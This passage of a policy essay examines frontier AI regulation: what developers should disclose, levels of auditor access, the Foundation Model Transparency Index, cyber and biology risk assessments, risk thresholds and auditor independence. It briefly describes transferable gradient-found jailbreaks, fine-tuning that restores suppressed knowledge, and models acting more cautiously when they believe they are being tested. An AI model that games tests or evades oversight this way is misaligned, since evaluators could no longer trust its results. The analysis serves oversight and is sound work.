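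Frontier laws, by contrast, exempt most companies. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers about five to eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the direct costs fall mainly on the market leaders. Companies like Millrace, which are big enough to be covered but earn little, are most at risk. Brundage and colleagues warn that startups unable to undergo even a basic audit might decide not to launch products, which is a good reason not to extend audits to every developer. Smaller companies that are legally exempt from audits could still lose customers if banks and governments come to insist on audited models.

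While SB 53 was under debate, California's legislators responded to concerns about its scope by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP therefore needs no safety framework under the bill. The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have been the largest new cost for the companies still covered.

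## What outsiders need to see

Once a law covers a developer, it has to specify what the developer must disclose and to whom. A person choosing a chatbot, a hospital buying software and an official investigating a security breach need different facts, and some of the information that helps the official would also help an attacker.

### Eight kinds of information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting information by recipient. Developers would tell only governments about their training runs, model architecture and planned uses, because competitors could exploit those details. They would share test results, incidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts in fields such as biosecurity. This plan, from a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, leaves out deployers and the general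 public. Brundage and colleagues list what a company could open to auditors, from model weights to casual conversations with staff. The table draws on both lists and adds deployers and the public.

| Information | Question it answers | Who needs it, and in what detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data and compute** | What could the model have learned, and do special duties apply to it? | *Public:* a summary of sources. *Regulator:* compute figures and plans for large runs. *Auditor:* the data itself, to trace a fault |
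| **Test results and methods** | What can the model do, and how hard did the testers try to find out? | *Public and deployers:* results, conditions and known failures. *Auditor:* prompts, scoring rules and logs |
| **Safeguards** | What prevents misuse, and how often does it fail? | *Deployers:* which protections they must add. *Auditor:* versions of the model with and without safeguards |
| **Security** | Could someone steal the model or tamper with it? | *Public:* the general measures. *Auditor and regulator:* the details |
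| **Internal use** | What does the model do inside the company, and who monitors it? | *Public:* a short summary. *Auditor:* permissions and activity logs. *Regulator:* risk assessments |
| **Customers and uses** | How many people would a fault affect? | *Public:* statistics that identify nobody. *Regulator:* the main sectors and customers |
| **Incidents** | What has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong? | *Public:* causes and corrections. *Deployers:* prompt warnings. *Regulator:* full reports |
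| **Internal decisions** | Who knew about a risk, and why did they accept it? | *Auditor:* minutes, approvals and interviews. *Regulator:* the same material in an investigation |

Internal decisions are easy to overlook. If a model ignores corrections near the end of long documents, its test scores cannot show whether the developer knew about the problem. User complaints, approval emails and messages between engineers might show this, and all three are on the auditors' list.

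Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report near misses as well as actual harm, so that officials can learn about a weakness before it injures anyone. They recognise that a duty to share bad test results may discourage companies from looking for them. One of their remedies is to protect companies from liability that arises from reporting. This protection should cover only the report, not the underlying harm. Otherwise, a developer could escape an injured patient's lawsuit by reporting the harm to the government first.

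Under the proposed reciprocal rule, only developers that contribute information receive any. This gives companies a reason to join, but it withholds warnings from those least interested in safety. Anonymous reports would protect a contributor's reputation, though there are so few frontier developers that a competitor could often guess who sent one.

### From queries to company records

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, claims that its chatbot won't help anyone make a dangerous pathogen, and an auditor wants to check this. How much the auditor can conclude depends on what Larkfield lets them examine.

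With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read the answers. One dangerous answer disproves the claim, but even a thousand refusals leave many other requests untested. The results also depend on which requests the auditor chooses. If Larkfield learns what they are, it can train the chatbot to refuse them without fixing the flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access works for any kind of model, exposes few secrets and shows how the system behaves, which no document can do.

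Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word. Two chatbots might both refuse a request, but if an auditor could see from these probabilities that one of them had a 30% chance of starting a helpful answer, the auditor would know to test that one further.

With white-box access, an auditor can examine the whole model. The auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for wording that defeats the safeguards. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them this way on an open model, then discovering that they also worked on the closed ones. Some of these prompts look like gibberish, so a person typing questions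 is unlikely to have found them.

The auditor can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples. If the knowledge about pathogens quickly returns, Larkfield's safety training only suppressed it, and anyone who steals the weights or is allowed to fine-tune the model as a customer could recover it the same way.

Studying a model's internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. Querying the chatbot can only produce examples where it did or did not adapt. If a classifier cannot tell from the internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt. But the methods are imperfect, and as of 2024 researchers had thoroughly explained only how networks perform simple tasks.

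To learn how the model was developed, the auditor also needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results. The auditor might discover that Larkfield left a set of virology papers in the training data, or that its staff found a flaw and released the model anyway. But these records are a poor guide to what the model does now, and the company wrote them. The auditor needs both the records and the model to catch a mismatch between them.

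Casper and colleagues want every audit result to state what access the auditor had. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Such testing works reasonably well for checking whether a chatbot answers a particular question, but much less well for showing that no question will get a harmful answer.

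### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best record of what companies publish voluntarily is an academic index that started in October 2023. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators on resources such as data and compute, 30 on the model, its tests and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Two researchers independently scored each of 13 companies and agreed on 89% of the indicators. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

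The score measures disclosure, not safety. A company earns one point for revealing how much water it used in training and one point for publishing its risk evaluations, although the evaluations matter much more to someone worried about cyberattacks.

The table shows the five members of the Frontier Model Forum that all three editions scored.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 12 | 41 | 39 |
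| **Anthropic** | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| **Google** | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| **Meta** | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| **OpenAI** | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| **Average of these five** | 38 | 50 | 38 |
| **Average of all companies scored** | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The 2023 and 2024 results are hard to compare because the method changed. In 2023 the researchers relied on information that was already public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked companies to submit reports, in which they published new information on about 17 indicators each. The public therefore learned more in 2024, but largely because the researchers had asked companies for the information.

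In 2025 the researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and made many of the others stricter. A company had previously earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now had to list those it had specifically trained the model to have. Six companies sent no report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. These companies scored about half as much as the others. Some had probably published less, but the researchers also could not find facts that a company would have disclosed only in a report.

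The mix of companies changed too. The four companies that the 2024 edition did not score averaged about 22 points in 2025, while the nine returning companies averaged 49. The 17-point fall in the overall average therefore overstates how much the returning companies' scores changed.

Companies' answers to the same questions are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 contacted submitted reports, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, were exceptions, and IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 points. Voluntary transparency improved from 2023 to 2024, then fell at most of the companies scored in both 2024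 and 2025, though the index cannot measure precisely by how much.

### What published reports leave out

Companies publish much more about what their models can do than about how they tested them. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies reported capability evaluations, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it was trained on the questions.

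Companies reported less about risk. Four published risk evaluations when they released their models, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Seven disclosed the thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high. Brundage and colleagues similarly concluded in January 2026 that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or enough detail to show whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

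System cards can become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how human reviewers and automated classifiers detected misuse, and when the company suspended users. The company's 2025 card for o3 contained far less about enforcement, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

These findings cover models current in May 2025, before the main legal duties began. The new laws should improve the record on risk assessments and training data, although many companies have been slow to publish the data summaries that EU law requires. Neither California's law nor the EU's requires companies to publish enough for outsiders to repeat a test.

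Customers can also have some influence. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Business buyers take on some of a model's risks, so they have reason to ask about them. But the companies whose models probably used the most compute were among the most secretive about how much they used, so market pressure seems weakest on the developers for which special duties are most justified.

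### Trade secrets, security and misuse

Companies gave several reasons for not disclosing information to the index. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary. Google argued that its compute figures, combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, could help competitors copy its methods and help attackers find weaknesses. It also warned that details of training data could help someone poison that data by planting harmful material in it.

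Google is right that individually harmless facts can be revealing when combined. This is a good reason not to publish every technical detail, but it does not justify withholding the details from a regulator. Developers could give the regulator the exact compute figure and tell the public only which legal thresholds the model had crossed. IBM and Writer published their compute and costs in full, so disclosure is possible. Their example is weaker evidence about frontier developers, since IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build and rivals had less to learn from it.

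A company can name the kinds of security controls it uses without describing a server's defences, so security is a weaker excuse for secrecy than it first appears. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures. These included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information.

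Avoiding lawsuits is a less respectable motive for secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright cases discourage companies from revealing training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Secrecy is sensible for a developer, but the writers whose books it may have used are among the people with the best claim to know what the training data contains.

The danger of misuse is the strongest reason for secrecy, but it justifies withholding only the harmful details, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Outsiders can still learn how many prompts the testers tried, how many worked and whether the developer fixed the problem.

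### Sharing without publishing

An auditor does not need a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which the auditor sends programs to run on the developer's servers and gets back only the results. In their comparison, this allows every technique that full white-box access does, except copying the parameters. An auditor could also design a test on a mock model and then have it run on the real one.

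Auditors' access to a model's internal values needs supervision, because certain combinations of those values would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. Somebody has to check suspicious requests and settle disputes about them, or a developer could call any awkward request a security risk.

Auditors can instead work at the company in a closed research environment. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear sites. Brundage and colleagues add methods from company mergers, where a "clean team" sees both firms' secrets but stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A developer can also divide an audit between specialists so that no one person sees everything. Confidentiality agreements and professional penalties give auditors further reason to protect the company's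 secrets. Casper and colleagues note that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

Secrecy can protect the auditor's work too. If the developer never sees the test questions, it cannot train the model to pass them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested a method for this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The method used protected areas on computer chips to hide each side's material from the other. By January 2026 the trials had covered only small systems that no customers used, so they do not yet show that the method works for a frontier model.

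Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. This is better than leaving a blank in the report, because it removes the advantage of hiding bad evidence.

### Protection for outside researchers

Secure access helps only the people a company or a law selects. Academics and journalists usually test a model through an ordinary account, and the terms of service may forbid the tests they need to run. A researcher who tries to defeat a chatbot's safeguards can look like an attacker, lose her account and face a lawsuit.

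*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for researchers. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. A company might exclude its critics if it alone decided who qualifies, so the proposal would let independent bodies, such as universities, help decide.

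*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard forms for researchers to report flaws, company programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. Some attacks worked on both GPT-4 and Claude 2, for example, so a researcher who reported them only to OpenAI would have left Anthropic's users exposed.

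Protection for outside researchers needs limits because an attacker could pretend to be one. It could require researchers to avoid other people's data, stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, and give the developer time to fix it before they publish. Brundage and colleagues similarly want protection to depend on following established good practice. A company's promise of protection is useful, but the company can withdraw it, and it does not bind prosecutors. A law would be more dependable, especially for someone investigating a company that dislikes criticism.

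### When publication is enough

Publication works when outsiders can check the answer themselves. They can compare two versions of a safety framework, repeat a harmless test if they have its code and prompts, or see whether a company described its training data. They can also argue about standards. If Larkfield publishes its limit of 150 expert answers about pathogens, any biologist can object that it is too high.

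The same biologist cannot find out whether Larkfield ran the test three times and published only the lowest score. Checking that requires the test logs, and whoever reads the prompts must be someone the company and the public can trust with dangerous material. Records about identifiable customers, AI agents working inside the company and managers' decisions also require confidential access. California already makes developers describe what they remove from their published safety frameworks, and an auditor should be able to check the reasons for those removals.

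## How far risk assessments can be trusted

An auditor who can read all of a developer's records may still reach a wrong conclusion, because the tests behind those records can be too small, too easy or out of date. A risk assessment also depends on judgements about attackers, safeguards and how much harm society should tolerate.

### From naming a harm to releasing a model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers each step of an assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted.

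The first step in a risk assessment is to specify the harm. In Anthropic's scheme, a model reaches level CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

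Assessors then work out how the harm could happen. An attacker would have to choose or design an agent, produce it, check that it works and spread it, and could fail at any stage. Help with the whole process is more dangerous than a single answer, so Anthropic tests the model on long, multi-step tasks.

Anthropic ran many of the capability tests on an earlier version of the model without safeguards. Experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights worthy of a world-leading expert). No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

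Another exercise produced more worrying evidence. Teams of specialist or generalist biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists using the model largely closed the expertise gap in this exercise. The exercise had no comparison group without the model, though seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

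The next steps are to judge the safeguards and estimate the risk that remains. Anthropic lists classifiers that screen conversations in real time, access controls, rewards for people who report flaws, plans for responding to jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. With these in place, it considers the remaining CB-1 risk "low, but still not negligible".

Anthropic treats the model as having reached its CB-1 threshold, although it says this is hard to establish with full confidence. It concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, because the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic decided to release Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, including restrictions on some legitimate research.

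The capability tests produced numbers, but no formula converts an expert rating of 2 into a "low" risk. Changes are also hard to interpret without a number for the risk itself. In the same card, Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe caused by the model's own misaligned behaviour rose from "very low" to "low", and a reader cannot tell whether the estimate doubled or grew a hundredfold.

### What ten runs can establish

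Suppose a model attempts a simulated break-in ten times and fails every time. Its true success rate, meaning the share of successes over thousands of attempts, could still be well above zero. If that rate were 26%, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.74^10, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out only rates above about 26%.

Three successes in ten runs are compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at either end of that range, less than 3% of ten-run tests would give a result at least this far from the expected number.

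This uncertainty matters because an attacker can keep trying. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten test runs about 60% of the time, so testers could easily conclude that it was harmless. An attacker who ran it 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures.

AISI, Britain's testing institute, often works with samples of about this size. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model did better in May and solved a second range, Cooling Tower,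 for the first time. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

The table adds a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate behind each result. The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Range | Successful runs | Compatible true rate |
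|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview, April version** | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| **Mythos Preview, later version** | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| **Mythos Preview, later version** | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| **GPT-5.5** | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | At least 76% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | At least 78% |

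The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that Mythos Preview became more capable between versions. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Counting completed steps gives testers more information than counting only full solutions. The April version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

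Chance is a much poorer explanation for the Zero Energy results. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and even if it made only three, a split this clear between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

More runs reduce sampling error but do not correct a fault in the test. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research, with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The models had to take over the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password. They formed and tested theories about the defences and built their own tools.

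AISI misconfigured the network's router, so the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Every successful run started with this advantage, so even 1,000 successes would not show that the models could have broken in from outside.

AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and no security staff were watching for intruders. The simulated company used no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual today. The result therefore cannot be used to predict how often a real attack would succeed. All 12 runs were on the same network, so they are hardly evidence about what share of real companies the model could break into.

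Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. He did not claim that they could reliably break into any well-defended network.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not contradict AISI's result, because the two evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning. A report should list each target's defences, since a reader who sees only the word "hardened" could draw opposite conclusions from the two evaluations.

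### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model's high score on a biology test doesn't show that a novice could follow its advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

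The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The trial measured help from language models without safety classifiers.

The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that the models lowered the success rate. But with only nine successes, the result is compatible with the models making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

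Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They later calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other measurements suggest a small benefit. Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a language model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

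The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a novice might not notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

Language models make a clearer difference when novices only have to answer questions or write code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's figure of a 4.16-fold improvement compares odds; accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. A developer that tested only this kind of task could greatly overestimate how much its model helps a novice in the laboratory.

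The trial provides little evidence about Mythos 5.1, which is more than a year newer than most of the models that participants used. A newer model may give correct DNA sequences and explain a procedure better, but the user will still need steady hands and clean technique. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, especially for models with better tools or more skilled users. They also supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The trial is therefore a poor basis for either rejecting or confirming Anthropic's decision to treat its model as CB-1.

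### Tests that are too easy, too tight or too old

Testers can underestimate a model by giving it too little time or computing power. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) for each task in its main set of cyber tests. This limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, which a determined attacker could exceed.

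A test also becomes less useful once it is saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right. AISI's main set has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. By May, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. AISI could tell that the model was at least that capable, but not how much more it could do. Anthropic had a similar problem with a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored within the range for one of the company's risk thresholds, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

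Harder tests take time to build and may not stay hard for long. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it before the year ended. A wrong forecast like this matters for policy because a government might delay new safeguards until it expects models to need them.

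Small changes in method can alter the results too. When Anthropic updated how it runs a virology exam, the order of two older models reversed. Claude Opus 5 had led Mythos 5 0.59 to 0.56, but trailed it 0.55 to 0.59 after the update. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. That is reasonable, and it means a regulator should not base a decision on a gap of a few hundredths.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports research finding that frontier models answered somewhat more cautiously when they believed they were talking to AI company employees.

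Risk assessment results also go out of date when the model or its tools change, which sometimes happens without a new product being launched. For example, an earlier version of Mythos Preview could not solve Cooling Tower, but a later version with the same name did.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, that length would grow nearly sixfold between annual audits. The NCSC now advises British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027, so a company's defences may become inadequate even if it keeps using the same models.

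### How much risk is acceptable

A developer or regulator deciding whether a model should be released needs a rule for how much risk to accept, even if they can measure the risk perfectly. Three common kinds of rule can lead to different decisions.

A capability threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-2, identifies an ability that requires a response. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. It later planned to limit access to the model's most advanced cyber functions, initially to a group of testers. These thresholds are practical because developers can test for abilities more easily than they can estimate how many people will misuse them. But a threshold does not specify how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Two companies could agree that a model had reached CB-1 and still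 disagree about whether their filters made it safe enough.

An absolute limit specifies the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. A regulator might require the chance that a model causes a major catastrophe to stay below one in 10,000 a year, whatever the model's benefits. Such a limit protects people who would bear the risk but benefit little, but compliance is very hard to verify. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, so assessors have to estimate the risk from assumptions about attackers and safeguards.

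The US House text of the FRONTIER Act uses a third rule, under which a developer's safeguards are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The bill also excludes the risk from information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form. To apply this exclusion, an assessor would need a comparison like Hong and colleagues' group with only internet access.

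Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has a model that would produce $2 billion of benefits a year. The model also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that would cause $200 billion of harm, counting deaths and injuries as well as damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year, a tenth of the benefits, so the model passes the FRONTIER Act's test. Under an absolute limit of one in 10,000 a year, the model's risk would be ten times too high, and Larkfield could release it only after adding safeguards that stopped at least 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

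The case for release is that a ban would cost society an average of $1.8 billion a year. Some of the benefits might save lives, for example by helping hospitals fix weaknesses in their computer systems. A limit that ignores benefits could block a model that prevents more harm than it causes.

One reason to hesitate is that the people who gain from the model may not be the people an attack would kill. Another is that the calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the true chance were one in 100, the expected harm would be $2 billion, which would cancel out the benefits. Tests as uncertain as those on The Last Ones could not reliably distinguish that probability from the one assumed.

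Risks also add up across models. If ten developers each ran such a model for ten years, the chance of at least one attack would be nearly 10%, assuming independent risks, even though each model would pass the benefits test. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that existing models do not provide. If only the added benefits counted and a safer rival already supplied $1.9 billion of them, Larkfield's model would add only $100 million and fail.

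A regulator could combine the rules by setting an absolute limit on the risk of the worst, irreversible harms and weighing benefits against risks below that limit. The limit should cover the combined risk from all models, or at least become stricter as their number grows. Capability thresholds would then determine which models need this analysis, since estimating the probability of a catastrophe would be wasteful for a model that cannot help cause one.

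### Deciding with weak evidence

One could conclude from these weaknesses that risk assessments are too unreliable to base regulation on. If a regulator blocked a release because three chemists gave high ratings, the decision would certainly harm the company and its customers, but its benefit would be uncertain because another three chemists might have disagreed. Companies cannot plan around decisions like that, and a court would have trouble reviewing them.

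This is a good argument against bans that depend on precise measurements, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to run tests, protect model weights and report incidents. Those duties do not depend on an exact estimate of risk, and they can produce better evidence. Without the assessments, developers still have to decide whether to release a model, and a developer that releases one is relying on some estimate of its risk, even if it is only an executive's impression.

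Weak assessments can instead be seen as a reason for wider safety margins. An engineer who is unsure how much weight a bridge will carry makes it stronger than the best estimate requires. Anthropic similarly treated its model as CB-1 without being sure that it was. It also chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, which therefore block some harmless requests. OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it took precautions before it had established that Astra was at the Critical level.

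Wider safety margins can cause harm, because a security engineer whose request is blocked may leave a real weakness unfixed. The margins can also keep growing without limit, since nobody can rule out every danger from a capable model. A developer or regulator that restricts a model because of uncertainty should therefore state what evidence would justify lifting the restriction.

Some of that evidence would be cheap to collect. If a model failed all of 300 independent runs on a cyber range, instead of all of ten, the upper limit on its true success rate would fall from about 26% to 1%. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, although failed runs might cost more. The extra runs would remove most of the doubt due to chance, but they would not correct a faulty router or add the missing defenders.

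Reducing the uncertainty about biology takes much longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, a trial like Hong and colleagues' would need more than 600 participants, about four times as many as they had. Their trial ended in August 2025, and they published the results in February 2026. Waiting for such a trial could delay a model's release by many months. A developer that released the model first would need safeguards strong enough to handle a large effect, in case the trial found one.

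## Whether auditors can be independent

Risk assessments depend so heavily on judgement that readers have to trust the people who make them. Trusting them is harder when the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee, supplies most of the information and can replace an auditor it finds too strict. An auditor can mislead the public without lying, by accepting a narrow question, stopping when time runs out or leaving the worst finding in a confidential annex.

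### How a developer can influence the result

Time is the simplest constraint. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to assess Astra before its release. It got four and reduced the scope of its work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. The shortfall is public only because evaluators that adopt AEF-1 disclose their working conditions.

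A developer can also limit the scope of an audit. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI counts these agreements towards its commitments under the White House accord. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes much of the announcement and describes the terms.

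| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| **METR** | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
| **Transluce** | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
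| **Goodfire** | Study models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI often approves the individual members of these teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

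That is a reasonable defence of a pilot project. But as thezvi points out, none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so the assessments cannot replace a compliance audit.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to auditors. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Whoever is right, engineers who have followed the dispute have a reason not to talk.

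Evaluators also depend on developers for future work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, has heard evaluators say that they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). This pressure remains even when evaluators refuse payment. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

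### A randomised trial with polluting factories

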